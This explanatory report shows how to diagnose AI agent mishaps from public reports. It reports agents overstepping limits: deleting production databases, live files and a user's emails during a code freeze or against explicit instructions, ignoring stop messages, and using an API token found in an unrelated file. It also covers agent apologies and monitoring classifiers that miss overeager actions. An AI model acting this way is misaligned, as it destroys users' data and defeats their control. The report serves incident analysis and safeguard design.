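# Diagnosing AI agent mishaps from public reports: prediction error, misread objection or missing safeguard

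## The three explanations and the tests that separate them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, other software carries them out, and the model uses the results to choose the next ones. A chatbot's mistake gives the user a wrong answer, but an agent can run commands, delete email, move money and change a live website, so its mistakes can leave a user without files or savings. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the production database (the one the live service runs on) of a business called SaaStr. It did so during a code freeze, when the user had forbidden changes.

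Outsiders rarely see the records of an agent mishap. They have a post from the user, some screenshots, often an apology that the agent wrote when the user asked what had happened, and sometimes a company statement. Three explanations could fit this evidence. The agent may not have foreseen what its action would do. It may have foreseen the result but failed to realise that the user would object. Or the important fact may be that no safeguard stood between the agent's decision and the damage. The choice among these explanations affects what needs fixing. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a study that rebuilds reported incidents and runs agents on them, observe that a deletion can stem from a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task, and that each needs its own fix.

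### A test folder and a live website

In an invented case, a developer runs a small online shop and keeps a folder named test-data, full of leftovers from old experiments. She tells an agent to tidy it. The agent's program sends her request to the language model, together with standing instructions from the product's maker (the system prompt). The model replies with a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format, in this case a shell command that lists the folder's contents. The program runs the command and passes the output back to the model. Line 31 of the 40 lines is an entry called uploads, and a small arrow after its name marks it as a link. It looks like a subfolder but leads to a folder elsewhere on the disk, from which the live shop serves its product pictures. The model writes a short message about removing stale test files, then issues a command that empties every subfolder. The command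 follows the link, and the shop's pages lose their pictures. The developer asks the agent what it has done.

The *transcript* is the ordered record of this session's prompts, model messages, tool calls and tool outputs. A *reasoning trace* is text the model writes leading up to the deletion. An *after-the-fact account* is the explanation or apology it writes after the pictures are gone. The *hazard* is the feature of the environment that makes an ordinary action harmful, in this case the link. Tidying usually involves emptying subfolders, and doing so would have drawn no attention without the link.

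A *safeguard* is anything that could have stopped the command between the model's decision and the loss of the pictures. For example, the agent could have run under an account that cannot write to the live folder, or in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine, or the program could have paused and asked the developer to confirm. Commercial products have such checks. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the coding agent Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file, but users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company noticed that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Auto mode hands the approvals to a second model, which judges the riskier actions before they run. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that this had become the standard setting on several of its plans. A backup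 doesn't count as a safeguard here, because it can limit the damage only after the files are gone.

### What each explanation claims

*Prediction error* means that the agent wrongly predicted what its action would do, or made no prediction at all. In the shop, the model mistook uploads for another folder of leftover files. The fix is to get the agent better information, through a listing tool that shows where a link leads, a dry run that counts the live files a command would affect, a warning at the moment of deletion, or a model that checks what it is about to delete.

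*Misread objection* means that the agent predicted the result correctly but failed to infer that the user would not want it. In this version, the agent had followed the link and understood that the pictures belonged to the live shop. It had also noticed that most of them were three years old and that the disk was nearly full, and it concluded that a developer who wanted a tidy folder would be glad to lose them. More facts about the disk would not have helped, because the agent misjudged how much the developer's request allowed. The fix is clearer instructions, training on what people authorise, or a habit of asking when a request is ambiguous.

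*Missing safeguard* means that no permission limit, confirmation step or other check was in place to stop the agent's decision from causing harm. An engineer can add such a check without knowing what the model predicted.

Anthropic draws nearly the same line between the two kinds of bad decision. It calls a decision an honest mistake when the agent misjudges how far an action's effects will spread, for instance by assuming that only tests use a shared resource. It calls behaviour overeager when the agent understands the user's goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. Examples adapted from the company's incident log show how similar the two can look. One agent, told to cancel a user's job on a computing cluster, tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. Another, told to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a body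 of code), tried to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. A third tried to run a migration, a change to a database's structure, against a production database. Anthropic counts this as overeager, but the one-line description would equally fit an agent that mistook production for a test copy, and readers don't have the session that Anthropic's engineers could consult.

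Words such as "expected" and "inferred" need care when the subject is a program. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use comparable categories, such as failures of understanding and of decision-making, to generate hypotheses about observable behaviour, and they say they do not assume that agents think as people do. This report uses such words in the same limited way. Saying that an agent expected the pictures to survive means that its choice depended on information that they would, so different information would have changed the choice. That can be tested, at least in principle.

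### What would have stopped it?

Each explanation implies something about a session that runs exactly like the real one up to the harmful step, apart from a single change.

To test for prediction error, one tells the agent that emptying uploads will delete the live shop's pictures. If the agent now stops, it had been acting on a wrong expectation or on none. To test for misread objection, one instead tells the agent that the developer does not want the contents of uploads deleted. If the agent stops at this but would have carried on after hearing the consequence, it had the facts and misjudged what the developer wanted. To test for a missing safeguard, one leaves the agent's inputs as they were, adds a particular check, and asks whether that check would have blocked the command.

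The same answer can fit more than one explanation. An agent that made a prediction error will usually stop when it learns that the user objects, because it obeys even without knowing what the folder contains. An agent should therefore be expected to stop at the objection after either kind of bad decision, and the statement of the consequence is the main test for telling the two apart.

| The agent's decision | Told only the consequence | Told only that the user objects |
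|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Stops | Stops |
| Misread objection | Goes on | Stops |
| Did not foresee the result, and would have misjudged the user if it had | Goes on | Stops |
| Foresaw the result and gives the user's objection no weight | Goes on | Goes on |

An agent that did not foresee the result, but would have misjudged the user even if it had, behaves the same in both tests as an agent that foresaw the result and misjudged the user. Only evidence of what the agent had considered before it acted, such as a line in its reasoning trace, can separate the two. The first agent also needs more correction, because it has to be told both the consequence and what the developer wants.

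The wording of the added sentence affects what the test can show. "The developer would be furious to lose her live pictures" conveys both the consequence and the objection, so if the agent stops after reading it, we can't tell which of the two it lacked. Any unexpected sentence may also make a model more cautious, so the result should be compared with the effect of a neutral sentence of the same length. And since the same model can choose differently from one run to the next, "would have stopped" has to mean that harm becomes less frequent over many runs. Wang and colleagues have made changes of this kind to rebuilt incidents, but a reader of a public report can usually only ask which answer the evidence favours.

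Whether a check would have blocked the act depends on the check. If the program had asked the developer to approve a command that empties the subfolders of test-data, she would have clicked yes, because she had forgotten about the link herself. Her approval would have rested on the same prediction error as the agent's command. An account without write access to the live folder would have stopped the deletion regardless of what anyone believed. Checks can also block ordinary work. Anthropic tested its reviewing model on 10,000 actions from its staff's daily work and 52 real overeager actions. The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and let through 17% of the overeager ones. Saying that a safeguard was missing therefore explains little unless one names the safeguard, shows that it would have caught this command, and considers how much ordinary work it would also have blocked.

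### A question about the system

Prediction error and misread objection can't both explain the same result, because the agent either expected the pictures to be lost or did not. Evidence for one is therefore evidence against the other. A missing safeguard can occur with either. An investigator can't infer from the agent's write access to the live folder whether the model had correctly identified the folder.

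Nearly every incident that did damage can be explained by a missing safeguard, because for almost any mishap one can describe a check that would have prevented it. An agent with no write access, for example, cannot delete anything. Prediction error and misread objection explain why the agent chose the command. A missing safeguard explains why a bad choice led to a loss, and it concerns the system around the agent, including its permissions, its confirmation steps and the layout of the developer's disk. A full diagnosis covers both the choice and the loss, and explaining one does not rule out any explanation of the other. Ezell and colleagues take a similar view. They place an agent's errors closest to the incident and trace them back to the design of the system and the circumstances of its use, as complementary factors in one chain.

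A team can prevent another deletion by blocking the action, without first establishing why the agent chose it or what the model expected. According to Anthropic, the defence is to stop the action whether the agent was overeager, mistaken, hijacked by planted instructions or pursuing a goal of its own.

A missing safeguard can accompany any kind of decision, so a chart in which the three explanations add up to 100% depends on a convention of assigning each incident to only one. Wang and colleagues give each incident a single root cause. They use the label "unchecked authority" for high-impact actions that a human process would have held for confirmation or limited in scope. Their guide reserves it for incidents that no other label fits. This is a sensible way to keep categories from overlapping, but it makes the count under unchecked authority lower than the number of incidents in which a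 check was missing. For example, they classify an agent that breaks a code freeze while holding production database credentials as having disregarded an instruction, although a check was missing there too.

Even if a permission limit would stop the deletion in every version of the story, it still matters what the model had in mind. One reason is that permission limits cannot cover everything. The developer wants an agent that can delete some files, so the agent must still decide which ones to delete within its permitted range. Another reason is that a safeguard can itself misread what the user wants, as Anthropic's account of its reviewing model shows. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but found something in the session that looked like approval, and did not check whether that approval covered the action at hand. A user who asks an agent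 to clean up a proposed code change has not thereby agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

### Cases that need a finer cut

The label "prediction error" covers different kinds of false belief. The model may have been wrong about the current state, taking uploads for an ordinary folder when it was a link. Or it may have known about the link but been wrong about the command, supposing that the deletion would remove the link and leave the pictures behind it alone. Both are prediction errors because the model expected the wrong result. A tool that shows where links lead would help only with the first mistake, while a dry run would expose either. When Wang and colleagues label an incident "wrong target", because the agent acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount, the fault will often be a false belief about the current state.

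Some agents make no forecast. The model reads the listing and issues the command, and the transcript doesn't mention what the command will do. This still counts as prediction error because the same test detects it, which is whether the agent stops when told the consequence. The evidence is different, though, because there is no false statement to quote. Nor does the transcript prove that the model made no forecast, since a model doesn't necessarily write down everything its choice depends on.

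Suppose next that the developer had told the agent never to touch live files. That rules out misread objection, because the agent had no unstated objection to infer. Breaking a rule that the user has stated is called *instruction disregard*. The Replit deletion is an example, since the user had told that agent many times to make no change without permission. But the term doesn't explain why the agent broke the rule. An agent that mistakes the uploads folder for a test folder breaks the rule unknowingly, because of a prediction error. It is more alarming if the agent recognised the live pictures and deleted them anyway. As in cases with no stated rule, the way to distinguish the two is to tell the agent what the deletion would do and see whether it still goes ahead.

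An agent can also lose a rule partway through a session. Language models take in a limited amount of text at a time, so in long sessions many agents replace the earlier conversation with a summary, a step known as compaction. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant built with OpenClaw, an agent framework, that was told to suggest deletions from its user's mailbox but not make them. After a compaction the instruction was gone, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails. This counts as disregard because the agent is the whole program, including compaction, and the program broke a stated rule. But the model that chose to delete the emails no longer had the rule in its input, just as if the user had never stated it. A sterner rule at the start of the session would not have helped if the summary dropped that as well. The repair is to keep the rule where compaction cannot remove it, or to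 enforce it through permissions.

An agent can also make a slip in execution. For example, it may mean to delete one subfolder of test-data, but a stray space in the command splits the path in two, so the command also deletes another folder. The agent understood the request, what was on the disk and what the developer wanted. This is technically a prediction error, because the agent expected the command to do something else. But if the session is rerun from the same point, the agent will usually write the command correctly. Checking the form of commands helps prevent such slips, whereas improving the agent's understanding of the developer's wishes does not.

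Sometimes the task calls for the harmful step. If the developer had written "empty every subfolder, uploads included", the agent would have done as she asked. The prediction error would have been hers, and perhaps the agent's too. If the agent did know where the link led, it could reasonably have thought she knew too, and a model that second-guesses every explicit order would be of little use. When Wang and colleagues edited harmful sessions one element at a time, the task's request for the step, or the pressure in the task, was among the most common causes they could identify. Public accounts easily miss this kind of case because the person telling the story often wrote the request.

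Some agents foresee the consequence and recognise the objection but act anyway, so neither kind of misjudgement describes them. An attacker may have planted instructions in a file that the agent read. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice, though it tests each new model for it.

Several of these can be true of one event. The developer's wording may encourage the deletion, the arrow on line 31 of the listing may be easy to miss, and the model may be too ready to treat old files as rubbish. If changing any one of these would have saved the pictures, each is a cause, and no single one is the answer. The tests are harder to interpret when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the deletion. Removing only one then changes nothing, so a hasty reader will wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

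### Odds before and after a line of text

How much a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another depends on a ratio: how probable the evidence is if one explanation holds, divided by how probable it is if the other does. The numbers in the following example are invented. Take an investigator who starts at even odds between prediction error and misread objection, and who then finds that the model, just before the deletion, had written "this only affects staging" (staging is a rehearsal copy of a website). Suppose that an agent in the grip of a prediction error would write such a line with probability 0.6, and an agent that had misread the user's objection with probability 0.05. Bayes' rule gives

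P(prediction error | line) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.30 / 0.325 ≈ 0.92.

The line is twelve times as probable under prediction error, so even odds become twelve to one, or about 92%.

The investigator then reads the agent's apology, in which it calls the deletion a catastrophic failure of judgement. Agents write such things when users confront them, whatever led to the harm. If the probability of the apology is 0.9 under both explanations, the ratio is 1 and the figure stays at 92%. A longer or more contrite apology wouldn't change the odds either, unless it had some feature that is more likely under one explanation than under the other.

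The example's conclusion depends on the probabilities it assumes. The line has a probability of 0.05 under misread objection, rather than zero, because an agent that knew the folder was live could still have written that only staging was affected. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. If such mismatches are more common than the example assumes, and the figure should be 0.2, the ratio falls to 3 and the conclusion to 75%. Starting odds matter just as much. With the original figure of 0.05, an investigator who initially thought misread objection four times as likely as prediction error would also end at 75%.

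The absence of the line is also evidence. If the line appears with probability 0.6 under prediction error, it is absent with probability 0.4, compared with 0.95 under misread objection. An investigator who reads the whole transcript and finds no such line should therefore lower the probability of prediction error from 50% to about 30%. Someone who has only three screenshots should hardly change the 50% estimate, because the line may be in a part of the session that nobody posted.

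A missing safeguard can accompany either explanation, so it doesn't belong in this calculation as a third alternative. The model's statement about staging also doesn't show whether the account had write access. The calculation assumes that prediction error and misread objection are the only possible explanations. If a slip or a lost rule is also plausible, it needs its own starting probability and likelihood.

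### Knowing how it ended

The person who estimates those likelihoods usually knows that the pictures are gone, and that knowledge distorts the estimates. People who know an outcome judge it to have been more probable than they would have beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The classic demonstration is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Subjects read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Some were also told which outcome had occurred, though for most of these groups the report was false. In all 24 comparisons, subjects who were told an outcome gave it a higher average probability than subjects who read only the description. The average gain was 10.8 percentage points, roughly a doubling of the odds, and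 the odds rose more for outcomes that had seemed less likely.

Two of the follow-up experiments bear more directly on diagnosing agents. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without the report, they still put the reported outcome 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked them to guess how other students who had not seen the report would have answered, they overshot by 8.7 points. The second task resembles that of an investigator, who knows the result and has to judge what an agent could have foreseen without knowing it.

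The report also changed which facts looked important. Readers rated the relevance of the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, those without a report gave it 4.28, and those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78. The arrow on line 31 can seem more important in the same way. After the deletion, it is the only line in the listing that anyone looks at, but beforehand it was one of forty, and the instruction was to tidy up.

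FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 finding. One succeeded in 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failed, in 2024 and 2025. The evidence for hindsight bias extends beyond the 1975 design. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that identified more than 800 articles on the subject and calls the effect robust across many experimental conditions. Even so, Fischhoff's percentages cannot be used to correct a judgement about a software agent.

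The bias can affect both halves of the decision. It makes the consequence look obvious, so that the agent "must have known" the folder was live and prediction error seems a weak excuse. It also makes the objection look obvious, because the developer has since posted an angry account of the incident, and it is hard to imagine that her request could have been read as welcoming the deletion. With both innocent errors looking implausible, recklessness or defiance seems the only explanation left. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes how people also misremember their own earlier judgements, a component of the bias that can occur apart from impressions of inevitability and foreseeability. A developer may sincerely recall having thought the folder risky when she had not thought about it at all.

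In the invented example, hindsight bias distorts the estimate most when there is little evidence from before the act. Suppose, for illustration, that knowing the outcome doubles the odds an investigator gives to the agent having foreseen the loss. Without the line about staging, his probability for prediction error falls from 50% to 33%, although he has no evidence to justify the change. With the line, it ends up at 86% instead of 92%.

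People also judge the same conduct more harshly when it ends worse, which psychologists call outcome bias. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people three accounts of hospital incidents together with the findings of an investigation, and varied only what happened to the patient. Average ratings of staff responsibility, on a five-point scale, rose from 2.99 when the patient came to little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. Participants picked punitive recommendations 42 times in the mildest version and 67 times in the fatal one. Expertise in patient safety reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The rise in ratings was small, but it matters for agents because it shifts blame from the system towards the individual. Readers may blame a missing permission limit when a mistaken command wipes a scratch copy, but conclude that the model is dangerous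 if the same command wipes a company's records.

Trying to be fair does not seem to be enough, since Fischhoff explicitly told his subjects to disregard the outcome and they mostly could not. Withholding the outcome should help more. An investigator can give a colleague the transcript up to the command before the deletion, say nothing about what followed, and ask what the next command will do and whether the developer would mind. Rerunning the decision also withholds the outcome, because the model chooses again from an input in which the pictures are still there.

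## What users' posts and screenshots can establish

An investigator needs a transcript to show a colleague the case without revealing the outcome, and a working copy of the environment to rerun the decision. Readers of a public report usually have neither. What the affected user chose to post tends to mix text the agent wrote before the harm, the user's memory of what they had asked for, and the user's theory of what went wrong, which deserve different amounts of trust. In three incidents from 2026, almost everything the public knows comes from the person who suffered the loss.

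### The 48,218 files

In late September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, leaving mainly press accounts. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, he had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a "mirror", a test copy of the project. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead elsewhere, in this case to the live files. The agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror, and the script followed the junctions. It deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

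The hazard is the same as in the invented shop, repeated 614 times. But this developer had said that the originals were off limits, so the agent disregarded an instruction rather than misreading an objection. The accounts differ on whether the agent knew it was breaking the rule, so that question remains open.

In *I broke something*, the agent did not recognise the junctions as pointers. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, which quotes an archived copy of the post, describes a script whose protection for linked folders covered only the junctions themselves, not the directories nested below them. In a third version, from Centrum.cz's Czech report *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the script was meant to avoid following symbolic links, but this guard did not apply to junctions, which are a different kind of pointer.

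All three versions describe a prediction error, but not the same one. The agent was wrong about what was on the disk if it took the junctions for ordinary folders, or about what its script would do if it knew about them but wrote a protection that was too narrow. The Czech version may reconcile the two, because an agent can guard against links in general without noticing that these particular folders are a kind of link the guard misses. A dry run would have exposed either mistake by counting 55,550 files where the old mirror held 7,332.

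If the guard existed, it is also the best evidence of what the agent expected, because the agent wrote it before the deletion. An agent that knew the live files would be deleted, and did not care, would have had little reason to write one. So if someone had told it that the script would delete the live project, it would probably have stopped. The objection test is less simple, since the developer had already told the agent to leave the originals alone and it went ahead anyway. But an agent that doesn't know a folder leads to "the originals" can't apply that instruction to the folder. In a proper test, someone would have to name the folders and tell the agent that the user wanted to keep whatever was inside.

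The detail about the guard may be less reliable. The agent announced the deletion with the words "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something" and went on to describe what it had done. The description of the script may therefore be the agent's own after-the-fact account, repeated by the developer on Reddit and then by reporters. The script itself would settle the question, but neither TechRadar account reproduces it. The two accounts also disagree about the 7,332 files. In one, the agent successfully copied them, and in the other, it rightly deleted them. The subtraction gives 48,218 either way, so a reporter could give the correct figures without having understood the steps.

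Several articles about an incident may all rely on one user's account. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* repeats the version in which the agent failed to recognise the junctions, and credits TechRadar as its source. Someone counting articles would find two for that version and one for the faulty guard, even though the count rests on a single Reddit post.

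A user account without write access to the live folder would have stopped the script. Neither TechRadar account gives the permission settings, so readers can't tell whether the developer had switched off a check or the normal settings let the script run. A confirmation prompt might have helped as little here as it would have in the shop.

Reddit's commenters instead blamed the developer for keeping no remote backup. The post drew more than 1,400 responses in five days, and the bot that summarises such threads gave the consensus as "a major skill issue". The developer had himself written that he had not been using GitHub properly. The agent had also deleted the folders where Git, the program that tracks versions of code, stores its history, so he could not restore the files from his own machine. The missing backup and history explain why the loss was permanent. With a fresh copy on GitHub,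 the developer would have lost only an afternoon, but the agent would still have written the same script and deleted the same files.

### The DataTalks.Club database

Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free data engineering courses, left a much fuller record. On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the servers and database behind his course platform, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev published a timeline, quoted the agent and listed his own mistakes.

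The case depends on a feature of Terraform, a program that uses written descriptions to build and remove cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists the real resources it manages in a state file, and its destroy command removes everything on that list. The same command can therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on which state file is in the folder.

Grigorev was adding a new website to the setup that already ran the course platform. Claude had advised him to keep the two apart, but sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He was also on a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure, so when the agent ran it, it started building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run, and asked the agent to find and delete the duplicates through Amazon's command-line tool. Meanwhile,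 he fetched the old Terraform folder as an archive and pointed the agent to it for comparison. When the agent unpacked the archive, the old state file, which listed the production system, replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing. The agent then said it would use Terraform's destroy command instead, since Terraform had created the resources and removing them the same way would be "cleaner and simpler". This sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

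The order of these steps matters because the database was in danger only once the old state file replaced the new one. Nolan's (2026) *Fortune* report, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, attributes the root cause to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing state file did start the trouble, but by itself it produced only duplicates. If the agent had run destroy while the new state file was in place, the command should have removed the duplicates and left the database alone.

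The agent gave its reason for choosing destroy before it ran the command. "The resources" in its explanation seem to be the duplicates it had been deleting, which suggests that it expected to lose only those and favours prediction error. But the agent had unpacked the archive itself, so its session contained a warning that the state file had changed. In his timeline, Grigorev calls the destructive step an "auto-approve" command, so Terraform did not wait for confirmation. The list of what it was about to remove may have appeared only after the removal had begun.

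He later retold the story in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview published by Rootly, which sells software for managing outages. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on points that affect the diagnosis.

| Point | Newsletter | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Permission checks | He let the agent run the Terraform commands | He was using a mode that skips permission requests |
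| What he said about production | He asked the agent to work out which resources were new and which were production | He told it not to touch production, and to show him the list first |
| The agent's case for destroy | It would be "cleaner and simpler" | Deleting one by one was "boring" |
| His response | He did not stop it | He thought it made sense |

How to classify this case depends on whether Grigorev told the agent that production was off limits. His newsletter post-mortem, though long and candid, doesn't mention such an instruction, so someone reading only the newsletter could suppose that the agent had to infer the limit and classify the incident as a misread objection. If the interview is right, he had given the instruction, which rules out that category.

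The newsletter and the interview quote the agent's proposal differently, so at least one of the quotations isn't verbatim. The newsletter's version gives a reason that refers to where the resources came from, which hints at what the agent thought it was deleting. The interview's version contains no such hint and makes the agent sound impatient. An investigator who had only the interview might conclude that the agent was cutting corners, even though the word "boring" may only reflect how a person tells a story aloud.

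It is also unclear whether Grigorev approved the command. According to Rootly's summary, he did, but an agent in a mode that skips permission requests does not need approval, and in both accounts he mainly describes not stopping it. A confirmation step existed and failed if the agent asked and he agreed, but there was none if the agent only announced its plan.

The agent would probably have stopped if someone had told it that the state file now listed the production system. It had argued for keeping the two projects separate and, according to the later account, had been ordered to leave production alone. Grigorev had made the same prediction error as the agent: he still believed that only the duplicates would be deleted. He would have approved a prompt that asked only "run destroy?", but a list that included the production database would have been more likely to stop him. Commenters in a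 Hacker News thread, dsr12's *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), objected that the purpose of Terraform's two-step process is to let someone read the plan before carrying it out. They were discussing the earlier run, which created the duplicates, but their objection also applies to the destroy command. Deletion protection, which Grigorev later switched on both in Terraform and at Amazon, would have blocked the command even if nobody had read the plan, unless the agent had then disabled it.

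Who gets the blame varies with where the story appears. Grigorev wrote on X that Claude Code had wiped the database, in a post that deepakness copied in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*. In his newsletter he wrote, "This incident was my fault". Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* took the newsletter's view and attributed the loss to improper supervision. The statements are compatible, since the agent issued the command and he let it. Grigorev has an interest in how the story is told, because he teaches Terraform and the same newsletter promotes his courses, so a story that ends in a list of sound safeguards suits him. But such a blunder is embarrassing for an instructor to admit, which makes his account of his own part easier to believe. He can't establish what the agent expected, because all he knows about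 that is what it printed on his screen.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In one of the cases Wang and colleagues describe, an OpenClaw assistant lost its instruction in a compaction. The assistant belonged to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who posted about it in February 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a widely read blog, reproduced her posts and described her screenshot. The screenshot shows a series of the agent's commands in order, with notes the agent had written into them, which the other two cases lack.

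In one note, the agent announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. In others, it wrote of nuking the remaining old mail and looping until all of it was gone. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what was going on. She told the agent not to do it at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and repeated this in capitals at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, and she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed its processes.

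These notes come close to ruling out prediction error. The agent had written down what its commands would do, and they did it. Warning it that the emails would go to the trash would have added no new information. A reader can conclude this from the screenshot without relying on Yue's explanation of the cause.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and had objected in advance to it acting without her approval, writing "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Her real inbox, she wrote, was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* relayed this as established fact. The theory is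 reasonable because it explains why the same instruction worked on the small inbox and failed on the large one. But CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that the public has no session log, full prompt or report from the software's makers, so nobody outside has confirmed it. The same article, which draws on press reports, adds that Yue later said she had also encouraged the agent to be proactive. If so, the model could have retained both instructions and given the wrong one priority.

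When an agent loses an instruction, the agent as a whole has disregarded it, but whether the model that chose the commands misread an objection depends on the summary it received. If the summary kept the task of sorting the inbox but left out the order to wait, the model had to infer whether Yue would want to be asked. Getting that wrong is the same kind of misjudgement as misreading an objection, and a model better at inferring what people authorise might have avoided it. If the summary turned "suggest what you would delete" into "delete old mail", the model followed its input and the mistake was in the summary. If the summary kept the order to wait, compaction did not cause the mishap. Yue did not post the summary, and she may never have seen it.

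Her stop messages were a clear objection, but the screenshot shows only when she sent them, not whether the program had passed them to the model. An agent in the middle of a long run may hold new messages back until the run ends. If the model never received the message, the incident shows only that the stop control failed, but if it read "Do not do that" and carried on, it gave her objection no weight, which is the most worrying possibility. CoClaw found that OpenClaw's documentation lists plain phrases such as "stop" as ways to interrupt the agent, which makes the failure odd, but the public record does not explain it.

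Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* describes other screenshots in which the agent admits that it violated Yue's instructions and apologises. These don't prove that the rule was in the model's input during the deletion, because Yue may have reminded the agent of it by then. 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that the agent also edited its MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction, but a model might make the same edit after any complaint of this sort.

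The missing safeguard is much easier to establish. Yue had asked the agent only to suggest deletions, which it could have done with read-only access to her mail. It could also delete mail, and the public accounts describe no safeguard against that except a sentence in the conversation. Read-only access would have prevented the loss whether that instruction had vanished, been garbled or been ignored, and she didn't need to grant more until she was ready to approve the deletions.

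### Outside the frame

Yue's screenshot also leaves out relevant context. The "nuclear option" note refers to a keep list and a cut-off date that must have come from earlier in the session. If Yue and the agent had discussed the keep list, the agent had some reason to think she had agreed to lose the rest, more than if it had drawn up the list alone. People tend to post the most striking moments, so Yue may have left out the exchange that settled the list because it seemed less interesting.

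The public accounts also omit the model and the permission settings. None of the accounts by TechRadar or Grigorev names the model that Claude Code was running. OpenClaw can run on models from several companies, and the posts that Willison quotes do not identify Yue's. Readers therefore can't rerun the decision on the same model or tell which checks were in place. Permission settings can matter, as in a set of file deletions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In July Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said the deletions occurred most often when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox. Makers of coding tools routinely ask for this kind of information. The form behind Razumovskiy's *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a complaint on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, has fields for the software version, the model and a request ID that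 identifies the exchange. Posts on Reddit and X have no such fields, and few people would share a post because it included these details.

Sometimes the user blames the wrong program. In late March 2026, *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo* (mthwsjc_, 2026) drew attention on Hacker News to a bug report about a command that discards all uncommitted changes. The report was more technical than the three accounts above. The developer who filed it had seen his work vanish every ten minutes, and had checked for running Git processes ten times a second and found none. Over the next few hours, Hacker News users offered theories. One objected that Git could start and finish between such checks. Another, who had looked into it, wrote that Claude Code contained no code that would do this by itself, and guessed that the developer had scheduled the command and forgotten.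 A third said that Claude had reset his own work several times. The developer then found the cause, a bug in a tool he had built and left running for a test.

He had been right about the symptom. One commenter was right that Claude Code's own code was not the cause, but wrong in guessing that a scheduled command was. The third commenter may have been right about his own machine, but his experience was not evidence about this one. Grigorev's and Yue's accounts are better supported because both watched the agent issue the commands. Grigorev adds that Amazon's support staff found the request to delete everything in their system's records. The mistaken report came from someone who had only seen files revert and had guessed the cause. His correction is below the original complaint, where anyone who follows the link can read it. The Reddit post about the junctions is gone, and if its author has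 since learned something new about the script, readers of the press accounts have no obvious way to find out.

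## What the agent says about its own action

Users can't see what an agent expected, so after a mishap many ask the agent. The most widely quoted answer came from the agent in the code editor Cursor, after it deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's explanation in full and called it a confession.

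### Nine seconds in April

The deletion happened on 24 April 2026. According to Crane's post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send Railway commands on a customer's behalf, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation. The agent sent a single request containing the command volumeDelete and the volume's ID. This deleted the production database, which was stored on the volume, along with its backups.

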